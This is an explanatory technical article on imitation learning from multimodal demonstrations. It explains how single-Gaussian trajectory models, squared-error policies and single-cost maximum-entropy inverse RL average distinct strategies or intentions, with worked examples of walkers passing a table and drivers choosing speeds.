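# Multimodal human demonstrations and the averaging bias of unimodal trajectory models

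## Demonstrations that contain more than one strategy

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of an expert, usually a person, doing it. Engineers use them where showing a task is easier or safer than programming it. The simplest methods treat the recordings as slightly noisy performances of the same movement. But in continuous tasks such as driving, reaching or walking, people often solve the same problem differently from one another, and sometimes differently from one attempt to the next.

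Suppose we record forty people as each carries a full cup of coffee from a door to a desk, with a table in the way. Twenty-one pass the table on the left and nineteen on the right. Either side may be acceptable, the group may contain two kinds of people who want different things from the walk, or something on the floor outside the camera's view may have sent some of them the other way. The recordings clearly rule out that people aim for the middle of the table, yet a learner that reduces them to an average path and a spread around it produces an average path close to the middle.

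### Trajectories, costs and intentions

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, $x = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. In the coffee example, a state contains the positions of the walker and the cup, and an action is the next small movement. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person or other expert produced while doing the task. A cost is a function that scores how undesirable a trajectory is, for instance by adding up its length, spills and near misses with the furniture. Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

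A strategy is one distinct way of doing the task, such as passing on the left. A mode is a separate region of high probability in a distribution over actions or trajectories. In a large enough set of recordings, each common strategy should show up as a mode.

An intention is the cost that a demonstrator is trying to minimize. Two people with the same intention can use different strategies, because going left or right around the table may be equally good under their shared cost. They can also use the same strategy with different intentions, as when both go left but one hurries past close to the corner and the other swings wide to protect the coffee.

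### Copying the actions or inferring the cost

Behavioural cloning is the direct way to learn from demonstrations. It uses supervised learning on pairs of observations and demonstrated actions to fit a policy, a rule that maps what the machine observes to what it does next. The fit is often measured by squared error. Inverse optimal control, also called inverse reinforcement learning, is less direct. It infers the cost function that the demonstrator seems to have been minimizing, then plans with it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert drive. Behavioural cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no data for intersections the expert never visited. Inverse optimal control can learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which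 is useful anywhere in the city.

Inferring a cost runs into two difficulties at once. Many costs explain the same behaviour; a cost of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so it "explains" anything. And people are not perfect optimizers, so there may be no informative cost under which everything they did was exactly optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by treating behaviour as random, with a probability that falls as the cost rises:

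$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-\mathrm{cost}(x))}{Z}$$

Here $Z$, the partition function, is the integral of $\exp(-\mathrm{cost}(x))$ over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. A toy case with only three trajectories shows the arithmetic. Suppose passing left costs 1, passing right costs 1, and a detour round the edge of the room costs 3. The exponentials are 0.368, 0.368 and 0.050, so $Z$ is about 0.786, and the probabilities come out at 47%, 47% and 6%. Trajectories with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by $e$, about 2.7. (The formula as written assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Where chance intervenes, the model also multiplies in the probability of each outcome.)

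With three trajectories, $Z$ is a sum that can be done by hand. With continuous movement, it covers every path the body could take, and Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that the computation usually required grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Practical methods for continuous tasks therefore approximate $Z$, and the approximation matters when someone demonstrates more than one route.

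The name "maximum entropy" comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. They defined the cost as a weighted sum of measured quantities called features, $\mathrm{cost}(x) = \theta^\top f(x)$, where $f(x)$ lists the features of a trajectory and $\theta$ the weight on each. The average of $f$ over a distribution of trajectories is its feature expectation. Many distributions have the same feature expectation as the demonstrations, and the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no trajectory over another beyond what matching the features requires. This distribution has the exponential form above.

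The slope of the average log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$ is the model's feature expectation minus the demonstrators' average features. If the model's simulated walkers spend more time near the table than the real ones did, fitting increases the penalty for being near it. Fitting stops when the two averages agree. The result depends on the demonstrations only through their average features, which is harmless if all the demonstrators wanted the same thing but less so if they didn't.

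This model's distribution can have more than one peak. If the features are path length and closeness to the table, a walk on the left and its mirror image on the right have the same features, so the model gives them equal probability. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally rewarding roads from A to B, each of which gets a third of the probability. They contrast this with an earlier kind of model that spreads probability over the actions at each junction. Under that model, two roads that share their first stretch get a quarter each and the third gets a half, only because of where the roads fork.

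When movement is continuous, the model can favor one side of the table even though it assigns the same probability to all trajectories of equal cost. If the floor is wider on the left, it has room for more low-cost paths, so the model will predict more walkers there even if people choose each side equally often. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes lowering a trajectory's weight according to how many others have similar features.

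### Where the modes come from

Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, name three reasons why a dataset may hold several valid actions for the same observation: experts have different styles, some choices are equally good, and some of what guided the expert is missing from the observation. Put in terms of costs, these become several good routes under one cost, demonstrators with different costs, and hidden information. (Style fits the scheme a little awkwardly. A lifelong habit of passing on the left need not reflect any preference that a cost would capture.)

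In the plainest form of the coffee example, several routes are good under the same cost function. Grasping is another example. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that people may pick up a cup by its handle or its rim, and that the average of the two can be a grasp that doesn't hold. The routes don't need to have exactly equal costs. Levine and Koltun describe a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is worse overall. Small changes to the driving would only make it worse, so the demonstration is locally but not globally optimal, and it still carries good information about what the driver cares about on the road. The learner needs to pick one route and stay on it, but it hardly matters which one.

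Demonstrators with different preferences pose another problem. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. From these they learned what they call the drivers' collective utility function, a single set of weights on road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They assume that a driver trades off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, among other things. The 25 drivers probably didn't all make that trade in the same proportions, and a model with one set of weights has to treat any disagreement among them as noise. The single set still predicted well. On average, its most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took. Ziebart and colleagues also suggest learning from one user at a time for personal route recommendations. That is the natural approach when we know who produced each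 recording, but often we don't. The choice between modes does matter here, since a passenger who hates motorways would not want the route of someone who loves them.

Information hidden from the learner produces the same pattern in the data and is more dangerous. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the learner has only visual data. Suppose the driver brakes when a horn sounds and otherwise keeps going. The learner sees matching images followed sometimes by braking and sometimes not, so it finds two modes where the driver had only one sensible action at each moment. In a common formal version, set out in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), the expert's action is $a_t = \pi_E(s_t, c)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $c$ is a context that stays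 fixed for the whole episode. The learner sees only $s_t$.

A policy that reproduced both modes by braking at random in the right proportion would match the statistics of the data but drive badly. Inferring a cost function instead of copying actions does not by itself solve this problem. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) note in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that behavioural cloning and inverse optimal control both assume that the learner can see everything the expert used to decide. They give a test, based on a causal diagram, for whether imitation is still feasible when that assumption fails. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks in which the history of an episode gradually reveals the missing context. It finds that a learner with access to that history can eventually match the expert's average performance, provided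 its early mistakes are recoverable and it trains on situations that its own actions produce. Learners that train only on the expert's recordings tend to repeat their previous action.

Forty recordings of people walking round a table could have come from any of these causes. It would help to know who made each recording, when, and whether the room had changed. If the same person goes left on Monday and right on Tuesday in an unchanged room, the routes are probably equally good. If each person is consistent but people differ, different preferences or habits are more plausible. If everyone switches sides together, something in the room has probably changed. Many datasets include none of this information, so the learner has only the shape of the trajectories to use.

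### Several modes or one mode with scatter

Among the twenty-one people who passed on the left, one might clear the corner of the table by 40 centimetres and another by 55. This difference is scatter, or random variation around a single strategy. The maximum-entropy model accounts for scatter without modification, and Levine and Koltun adopted it because real demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal. They note that under the model the expert's behaviour becomes more regular when the stakes are high and more random when the options have similar value. The model therefore predicts tight scatter beside the table and looser scatter across open floor.

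Averaging works well for random variation within one strategy. The mean of twenty-one leftward walks is probably a smoother leftward walk than most of the originals, because the wobbles cancel. Averaging becomes a problem only when it combines walks from either side of a gap that nobody walked through.

Datres and colleagues define multimodality by the gap between strategies. For an observation $s$, they suppose that all the demonstrated actions fall into a finite number of sets $C_1(s), \dots, C_{K}(s)$, each a valid way to proceed, and that the smallest distance between any two sets is greater than zero. If $K = 1$, the data are unimodal at $s$, however widely the actions scatter. Applying this definition to real recordings takes some judgement, because a finite sample always has gaps and a stray demonstration may fall in a real gap between strategies. The number of modes also depends on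 the moment and on how far ahead one looks. At the door, the first steps towards the left and right sides of the table may be nearly the same, so the two strategies separate only over a longer stretch of movement. Once a walker is level with the table, they have already chosen a side, and the next action has one mode again.

Demonstrations that share a mistake, such as knocking a cup over in the same way, also form a cluster, so a cluster can represent either a strategy or an error. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) presents a method for sorting good demonstrations from bad ones and tests it on a task in which people grasped an object from different sides. The method's learned representation grouped the valid grasps together and kept the erroneous demonstrations apart. Other representations split the valid grasps into separate clusters, just as they did with the bad demonstrations.

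Inferring a single intention from a single mode is also unsafe. If people's caution varies smoothly from reckless to timid, the distances at which they pass the table will form a single broad hump, even though the dataset contains many intentions.

### Two kinds of averaging

A unimodal model is one whose distribution has a single peak. Averaging bias is the error such a model makes when it places its prediction, or the objective it infers, between modes or intentions that are really distinct. It takes two forms. A model that fits one Gaussian over trajectories, or a policy trained by squared error, can average the movements, and the result is a path through the table. A model that fits one cost to everybody can average the objectives, and the result is a set of priorities that no demonstrator holds. (Imitation fails in other ways too. A cloned policy can make small errors that carry it into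 situations nobody demonstrated, which is a separate problem with its own remedies.)

Either form can occur without the other. If all forty walkers share one cost function and happen to split between the two sides, a learner may recover that function correctly and still predict a collision, because it fits a single Gaussian to the paths. If all forty go left, but half are hurrying and half are being careful with the coffee, the average path is walkable. The cost function inferred from it, however, favors a moderate speed and a moderate distance from the table, which is too slow for the hurried walkers and too risky for the careful ones.

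## How a single Gaussian averages distinct trajectories

A Gaussian fitted to both routes round the table predicts a walk through it, even when data are plentiful and the optimization works perfectly. To see why, take one number from each demonstration: the walker's sideways offset $x_i$ at the middle of the table, negative on the left and positive on the right. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ under which the $n$ recorded offsets are most probable. That means maximizing

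$$\ell(\mu,\sigma^2) = -\frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2$$

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\mu$ is $\sum_i (x_i-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which is zero only when $\mu$ is the average of the data. Setting the slope with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2$, the variance of the data. If each demonstration is a vector of numbers, the same calculation gives the data's mean vector and covariance matrix. Nothing else about the data affects the fit, so two tight clusters and one broad hump produce the same Gaussian if their means and covariances are equal.

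Suppose the data contain several strategies, and strategy $k$ has proportion $w_k$, mean $m_k$ and covariance $S_k$. Writing each deviation from the overall mean as $(x - m_k) + (m_k - \mu)$ and averaging the squares splits the fitted covariance in two (the cross terms average to zero):

$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k S_k + \sum_k w_k (m_k-\mu)(m_k-\mu)^\top$$

The first sum measures the scatter within strategies, and the second measures the distance between them. A single Gaussian has only one covariance to represent both, so it models a choice between two routes as very large variation around one mean trajectory.

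### A worked example at an obstacle

Suppose half the offsets cluster around $-1$ and half around $+1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the obstacle spans $-0.6$ to $0.6$. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$, of which 99% comes from the distance between the strategies. Its most likely offset is therefore the centre of the obstacle, and about 45% of the offsets sampled from it are collisions. The demonstrators collide only when they err by at least four standard deviations towards the obstacle, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

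Recording more people does not help. Three walkers have a 1 in 4 chance of all passing on the same side, in which case the Gaussian describes that side well. With ten walkers, the chance falls to 1 in 512. As the dataset grows, its mean and variance approach 0 and 1.01, so a bad fit becomes more certain.

An uneven split moves the mean but doesn't remove the problem. If a fraction $w$ of people pass on the right, the mean is $2w-1$ and the variance is $0.01 + 4w(1-w)$. In the coffee example, where twenty-one people went left and nineteen went right, the mean would be $-0.05$. With 70% on the right, the mean is 0.4, which is still inside the obstacle, and about 45% of samples collide. The mean clears the obstacle only when more than 80% of people choose the same side. With 90% on the right, the mean is 0.8, which is safe, although only about 2% of the people who passed on the right came that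 close to the obstacle, and about 36% of samples still collide.

### From one offset to a whole path

Probabilistic movement primitives, introduced by Paraschos, Daniel and colleagues (2013), are a standard way in robotics to fit one Gaussian to entire movements. They represent a movement as a distribution over trajectories. The position at time $t$ is $y_t = \phi_t^\top \omega + \epsilon_t$, a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, typically overlapping bumps spread along the time axis, plus noise. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a procedure that fits a weight vector $\omega$ to each demonstration, then fits one Gaussian to these vectors. *Residual Robot Learning for Object-Centric Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) obtains the mean $\mu_\omega$ and covariance $\Sigma_\omega$ by maximum likelihood, so the derivation above applies unchanged.

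Stacking the basis functions for all times into a matrix $\Phi$ turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over trajectories, with mean $\Phi^\top \mu_\omega$ and covariance $\Phi^\top \Sigma_\omega \Phi$. Trajectories are linear in the weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the fitted curves at every moment. If the walks on the right mirror those on the left, the mean trajectory is a straight line through the table.

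The covariance still captures the fact that people stay on the side of the table they chose. Suppose that the small wobbles at the table's front and back edges are independent. The offset at each edge has variance 1.01, and the covariance between the two offsets is 1. An engineer can condition a movement primitive on a via-point, a position the path must go through. With a via-point of $+1$ at the front edge, the predicted offset at the back edge has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.14, which is a good walk on the right. But the model doesn't capture the fact that people have to choose a side. With a via-point of 0, it predicts a path through the table, with the same standard deviation.

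Older and more elaborate primitives avoid some of this averaging. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) describes dynamic movement primitives, which steer a simulated spring and damper along a demonstrated path and can learn from a single demonstration, leaving nothing to average. It also describes a library of such primitives in which a gating network weights the components and the robot follows the weighted sum. That sum could still fall between two strategies if the network gave them similar weights. A mixture that uses one component at a time avoids this problem. *Mixture Models for the Analysis, Edition, and Synthesis of Continuous Time Series* (2021) obtains one by fitting several Gaussians to the weight vectors, and *Active Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2019) starts a new primitive whenever a demonstration lies too far from all existing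 ones.

### Policies trained by squared error

A regression policy outputs one action for each observation and has no explicit Gaussian in it. It averages all the same. For an observation $s$, let $a$ be the demonstrated action and $c$ the policy's output. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-c)^2 \mid s\big] = \mathrm{Var}(a \mid s) + \big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid s]-c\big)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c$ is the conditional mean, the average of the actions that demonstrators took given that observation. Fitting a Gaussian with a fixed variance gives the same answer. A larger network only gets closer to this mean. In the obstacle example the error cannot fall below 1.01, and an error of that size could come from either two careful groups or one very erratic group.

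Minimizing absolute error has less predictable results. The median minimizes this error, and with two equal clusters at $-1$ and $+1$, every output in the gap between them has an expected error of 1. The expected error at the centre of either cluster is slightly higher, at 1.04, so training does not push the output away from the obstacle. With a 60:40 split, the median jumps to about 0.9, inside the larger cluster. This avoids the obstacle when the output is a single number, but separate medians for several coordinates can still combine into an action that nobody took.

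The classic example is inverse kinematics, the problem of finding joint angles that put a robot's hand in a given place. Bishop's *Mixture Density Networks* (1994) used it to show how the average of several correct answers can be wrong. An arm that moves in a plane and has two 50 cm links can reach a target 71 cm straight ahead with the shoulder at 45° and the elbow at $-90°$, or with the shoulder at $-45°$ and the elbow at $90°$. Averaging these solutions gives 0° at both joints, which straightens the arm and puts the hand 29 cm past the target. Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs a mixture distribution instead of one answer. Discarding all the examples with one elbow position would also fix the average, but Datres and colleagues point out that the robot may need the discarded solution when an obstacle or a joint limit rules out the other.

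### Forward and reverse divergence

If a single Gaussian cannot describe both strategies, we can still choose which mistake it should make. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it depends on the order in which we take them. Let $p$ be the distribution of demonstrations and $q$ the model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

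The integral on the left is the forward divergence. Its only term involving the model is the negative average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so with unlimited data, maximizing likelihood also minimizes this divergence. The integral on the right is the reverse divergence. As *f-GAIL* (2020) explains, the two behave differently because they weight disagreements differently. The forward divergence weights them by $p$, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something people did. The reverse divergence weights them by $q$, so it heavily penalizes a model that produces something people almost never did.

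The obstacle example shows how strong these preferences are. The figures below use natural logarithms and compare the fitted Gaussian with one placed on the right-hand cluster alone.

| Model | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 0, variance 1.01 | 1.6 | 18.2 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.01 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

The model that collides 45% of the time scores much better under the forward divergence, which heavily penalizes leaving out half the demonstrators. Under the reverse divergence, the penalty for leaving them out is only $\log 2$, or 0.69. When the clusters are equal in size, fitting either one is equally good. With a 70:30 split, the reverse divergence is 0.36 for fitting the larger cluster and 1.20 for the smaller one, but both are local minima, so an optimizer that starts near the smaller cluster may stay there.

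In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that a learner often needs only one strategy. Their simplest test has three actions. The expert picks $a$ or $b$ with equal probability and never picks $c$. The learner can always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or follow a blend that picks $a$ and $b$ with a small probability each and $c$ the rest of the time. If the blend picks $c$ 98% of the time, its forward divergence is $\log 50$, about 3.9, while always choosing $a$ has an infinite forward divergence because it never produces $b$. Minimizing forward divergence therefore selects the blend, which picks the wrong action on 98% of attempts. The blend's reverse divergence is infinite, so minimizing reverse divergence selects a single correct action instead.

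Ke and colleagues also computed the exact divergences for every policy on a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. Again, only minimising the reverse divergence gave a policy that followed one of the expert's routes. Minimising the forward divergence gave a policy that interpolated between the routes, as did minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. They show that the Jensen-Shannon divergence underlies generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method that trains a policy against a classifier.

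The reverse divergence is harder to minimize because it requires the demonstrators' density wherever the model puts its samples, which is unknown. Maximum likelihood requires only the model's density at the demonstrations. Ke and colleagues estimate the reverse divergence with a trained discriminator and warn that an accurate estimate may take exponentially many samples. Their larger experiments, on simulated walking and reaching, are also weak evidence on multiple strategies, because the demonstrations came from a trained policy with only one mode and the algorithms needed some of the true reward mixed in before they converged reliably.

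*Expected Information Maximization* (Becker, Arenz and Neumann, 2020) gives a more stable procedure and tests it on data with several modes. The procedure trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's samples, and uses it to estimate the log-ratio of the two densities. It then updates the model to reduce the reverse divergence, with a penalty for moving far from the previous version, and repeats. In the paper's opening example, a robot arm can reach a target by going above or below an obstacle. A single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood hits the obstacle and misses the target, while a Gaussian fitted with the reverse divergence takes one of the two routes and reaches the target.

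Becker and colleagues also fitted mixtures of Gaussians, and the results show that adding components does not necessarily prevent averaging. In one task, paths cross an image with three obstacles and pass above or below each, which makes eight strategies. About 13% of the demonstrations hit an obstacle. Mixtures fitted by maximum likelihood did badly even with eight components, because they missed some modes and some of their components averaged over several others. Mixtures fitted with the reverse divergence captured most of the modes and avoided the averaging. On recordings of real city traffic, their samples also stayed on the road more often than those of the maximum-likelihood mixtures. On recordings of pedestrians, bikes and cars, they did so only after the researchers gave the classifier a map of the road.

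Later work has adopted the reverse divergence, and *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) gives the divergence's tendency to favour single modes as one reason. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) describes the trade-off as safer behaviour with less variety. This trade-off is a good one as long as the routes serve the same intention.

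### When the average is a valid action

Averaging is harmless when every point between the strategies is also valid. If we remove the table and people keep walking at offsets of $-1$ and $+1$ out of habit, 0 is still a good place to walk. If half of them walk at 1.0 metres per second and the other half at 1.4, a robot that moves at 1.2 probably bothers nobody. An average always lies inside the convex hull of the data, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points, so the average is valid if everything inside that shape is valid.

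This protects the mean but not samples from the Gaussian. Suppose the room has walls at offsets of $-1.3$ and $1.3$ but no table. A demonstrator hits a wall about once in 700 walks, while roughly 20% of the model's samples do, because the distance between the two groups inflates the Gaussian's variance.

When a policy succeeds by averaging, Datres and colleagues attribute the success to a lucky match with the task rather than to faithful imitation. That seems right when nobody has examined the space between the demonstrated strategies. But an engineer can often examine it, and a regression policy may then be a reasonable choice.

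### Four navigation tasks

Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks in a unit square, with 1,000 demonstrations each, to study averaging when the number of strategies is known in advance. The policy takes one small image of the starting position, obstacles and goals, then outputs the entire 60-point path without correction.

| Task | Strategies | Layout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 2 | Circular paths around obstacles |
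| Sequential | 4 | Two left-or-right decisions in a row, with three obstacles |
| Radial | 16 | Evenly spaced goals around a common start, with obstacles between neighbouring directions |
| Corridor | 16 | Sixteen corridors between a common start and a common end, separated by fifteen obstacles |

A path succeeds if it avoids every obstacle, ends within 0.1 of a valid endpoint, and is at least 0.8 times as long as the average demonstration. The length rule excludes paths that reach an endpoint without following a real route.

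The regression policy never succeeded on any of the four tasks, while the policies that sample their actions all succeeded at least a third of the time on each. The regression policy's paths ran between the valid routes, as the theory predicts, although Datres and colleagues used absolute error instead of squared error. Minimizing absolute error fits the median, which would be closer to the majority strategy if there were one, but they balanced the strategies exactly.

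Each zero score averages three training runs of 1,000 attempts each, but represents fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The layout of a task is fixed and a regression policy gives the same output for the same image, so the attempts within a run mostly repeat a few paths. Still, every run on every task scored zero, and the geometry explains why.

The geometry of the task matters more than the number of strategies. In the radial task, paths in opposite directions should largely cancel, so the average hardly moves from the start. In the corridor task, the number of corridors is even, so there is an obstacle in the middle. With seventeen evenly spaced corridors, the averaged path might have gone down the central one and counted as a success.

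## How a single cost averages distinct objectives

A learner that infers a cost can avoid the path through the table, but maximum-entropy fitting still averages the features of the demonstrations. When the demonstrators have different intentions, the cost fitted to those averages may not match any demonstrator's.

### What the fit takes from the data

With a linear cost $\theta^\top f(x)$, the average log-likelihood of $n$ demonstrations is

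$$L(\theta) = -\theta^\top \bar f - \log Z(\theta), \qquad \bar f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

The slope of the first term is $-\bar f$. The partition function $Z$ is an integral of exponentials, and differentiating each exponential brings down a factor of $-f(x)$, so

$$-\nabla_\theta \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\int f(x)\,e^{-\theta^\top f(x)}\,dx = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f(x)]$$

Adding the two gives

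$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f(x)] - \bar f$$

which is the model's feature expectation minus the observed average. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this gradient for continuous walking trajectories. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that sets these methods beside economists' models of repeated choice, give it with the opposite sign because they work with rewards.

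The Hessian of $L$ is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so $L$ is concave and has no inferior local maxima. A better optimizer therefore won't correct a fitted cost that is wrong.

$L$ depends on the demonstrations only through $\bar f$. In a fixed setting, where $Z$ is always the same function of $\theta$, two datasets with equal average features have the same likelihood at every $\theta$ and yield the same cost. This holds even if one dataset came from ten people who agree and the other from two groups of five that disagree with each other.

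Ziebart and colleagues draw on an earlier result: if a model matches the demonstrators' average features, its expected cost equals their average cost, for any cost that is linear in those features. If everyone has the same intention, the model therefore does as well as the demonstrators by their own standard, even if its weights are wrong. The guarantee is much weaker if intentions differ, because the model then does only as well by any one person's standard as the whole group does on average, including the people who were trying to do something else.

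### Four drivers

Suppose four people drive along the same empty road. Two are cautious and drive at 19 and 21 metres per second. The other two are in a hurry and drive at 29 and 31. The features are the speed $v$, which averages 25, and its square, which averages 651.

A density proportional to $\exp(-\theta_1 v - \theta_2 v^2)$ is a Gaussian with mean $-\theta_1/2\theta_2$ and variance $1/2\theta_2$. To match the averages, it needs a mean of 25 and a variance of $651 - 25^2 = 26$, which gives $\theta_2 = 1/52$ and $\theta_1 = -25/26$. Completing the square and dropping a constant, the fitted cost is

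$$\mathrm{cost}(v) = \frac{(v-25)^2}{2 \times 26}$$

Fitted separately, the cautious pair would have given $(v-20)^2/2$ and the hurried pair $(v-30)^2/2$.

The target of 25 metres per second is the obvious error, since nobody drove within 4 metres per second of it. The target also depends on the mix of drivers. With three cautious drivers for every hurried one, it would be 22.5, even though neither group's preferences would have changed.

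The other error, which is easier to miss, is that the fitted cost rises too slowly away from its target. The precision of a Gaussian, the reciprocal of its variance, measures how steeply the cost rises. Each pair has a variance of 1 and so a precision of 1. The pooled variance is 1 plus 25 for the distance between the pairs, so the fitted precision is 1/26 of each group's own. At a speed 10 above their respective targets, a cautious driver's cost rises by 50 and the fitted cost by 1.9. The fitted cost therefore describes a driver who hardly cares about speed, although all four drivers have firm preferences.

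A single driver who aims for 25 and rarely looks at the speedometer might produce speeds of 17.8, 25, 25 and 32.2, which have the same averages as the original four, to within rounding. The fitted cost describes that driver well. But the algorithm receives the same two averages in both cases, so it must return the same answer.

The guarantee about matching costs holds here too. By the cautious drivers' standard, speeds drawn from the fitted model have an expected cost of 25.5, which is exactly the average for the four recordings but far above the cautious drivers' own average of 0.5.

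### Trading the fitted cost against another

A planner rarely minimizes a speed cost alone. Suppose the road is wet and an engineer adds a second cost, $(v-15)^2/2$, for the risk of skidding. The sum of two quadratic costs has its minimum at the precision-weighted average of their targets.

| Speed cost | Best speed on its own | Best speed with the skidding cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious pair | 20 | 17.5 |
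| Hurried pair | 30 | 22.5 |
| Single fitted cost | 25 | 15.4 |

The planner chooses a speed between those of the groups on a dry road, but on a wet road it goes slower than even the cautious drivers would. It would have chosen a speed of 20 with the false target and the correct precision, so the weak precision accounts for the rest of the drop. Someone who saw only the wet-road behaviour might conclude that the demonstrators were timid.

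This distortion can occur without a cost from outside. If all four drivers keep to the middle of the lane equally carefully, the same fit will estimate the importance of lane-keeping correctly but underestimate the importance of speed by a factor of 26, so the ratio between them will be wrong for every driver in the data.

If a learner keeps a single cost but allows some demonstrators to be noisier than others, it can mistake a different goal for incompetence, which is arguably worse than averaging the goals. Suppose the learner knows which drivers form each pair, and it fits one target shared by all the drivers but a separate variance for each pair. The likelihood then has two equally high peaks, at targets of about 20.1 and 29.9. At the first peak, the cautious drivers appear to be experts, and the hurried drivers appear to aim for 20 and miss by about 10.

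Fitting a separate noise level for each demonstrator can fail even when demonstrators share one true cost and differ only in skill, which is where it should work best. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct datasets on which a maximum-entropy fit of this kind keeps an error of constant size. On the same data, their own method comes arbitrarily close to the right answer by keeping only the costs compatible with every demonstrator's stated skill. They attribute the difficulty to maximum likelihood's tendency to assign high reward to frequent behavior, whether or not it is optimal.

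### One cost with two minima

None of this means that a single cost must have a single minimum. At the obstacle, where people pass at offsets of about $-1$ and $+1$, the features could be the squared offset $x^2$, for the length of the detour, and $1/x^2$, for closeness to the obstacle. (Kretzschmar and colleagues use a feature of the second kind, the inverse squared distance to the nearest obstacle added up over the walk.) Fitting gives both features a weight of about 12.5:

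$$\mathrm{cost}(x) = 12.5\left(x^2 + \frac{1}{x^2}\right)$$

This cost has two minima, at $-1$ and $+1$, with a spread of about 0.1 around each. At the obstacle's edge, 0.6 from the centre, the probability density is less than a millionth of its peak. Pooling the groups does no harm because mirror-image walks have the same features, so the pooled average equals each group's average. The model would need another feature to reproduce an uneven split between the sides.

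For the four drivers, the features $v$ and $v^2$ allow only single-Gaussian models. If we add $v^3$ and $v^4$, the fitted cost has two minima, at speeds of about 19.7 and 30.3, and the density at 25 falls to roughly 1% of its peak. The driver who ignores the speedometer now gets a different cost from the four drivers, because the average of $v^4$ is different.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) makes the cost more flexible by replacing the weighted sum with a neural network that computes a reward for each state. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to each state's reward is the difference between how often the demonstrators visited that state and how often the model does. These visit frequencies are still averages, but there is one for each state, so far fewer datasets produce the same fit.

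### When one cost is enough

Suppose that group $k$ makes up a proportion $w_k$ of the demonstrators and has cost weights $\theta_k$. One cost reproduces the pooled behaviour exactly if some $\theta$ satisfies

$$\sum_k w_k\, p_{\theta_k}(x) = \frac{\exp(-\theta^\top f(x))}{Z(\theta)}$$

This is true whenever the groups share the same weights, and it can be true when they don't, given enough features. A cost of $-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the pooled distribution, reproduces any mixture of people perfectly. Rawat and Rust describe the version for sequences of decisions, which they call the trivial estimator. It sets the reward for an action to the logarithm of how often people take it in that state, and it fits observed behaviour perfectly without recovering the true reward.

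The number of costs needed therefore depends on what they are for. One cost with two minima is enough to predict traffic on the same road, but not to drive a particular passenger, because a planner that minimizes it may settle on 20 or 30, whichever minimum its optimizer reaches first. The difference matters to a passenger who is late for a train, but in the table example either minimum will do.

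Some demonstrations disagree because the demonstrators have different objectives. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, give the example of taxi drivers who take different routes between the same two places because one passenger asked for the cheapest trip and another for the fastest. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the typical trajectories of each intention form mostly distinct clusters in feature space, and looking for such clusters is a useful first check on any dataset. With the features above, walks on opposite sides of the obstacle coincide in feature space, while the four drivers form two clusters, with average features of $(20, 401)$ and $(30, 901)$. Clusters suggest different objectives but don't prove them, because the walkers would also separate if someone added a feature for the side they passed on.

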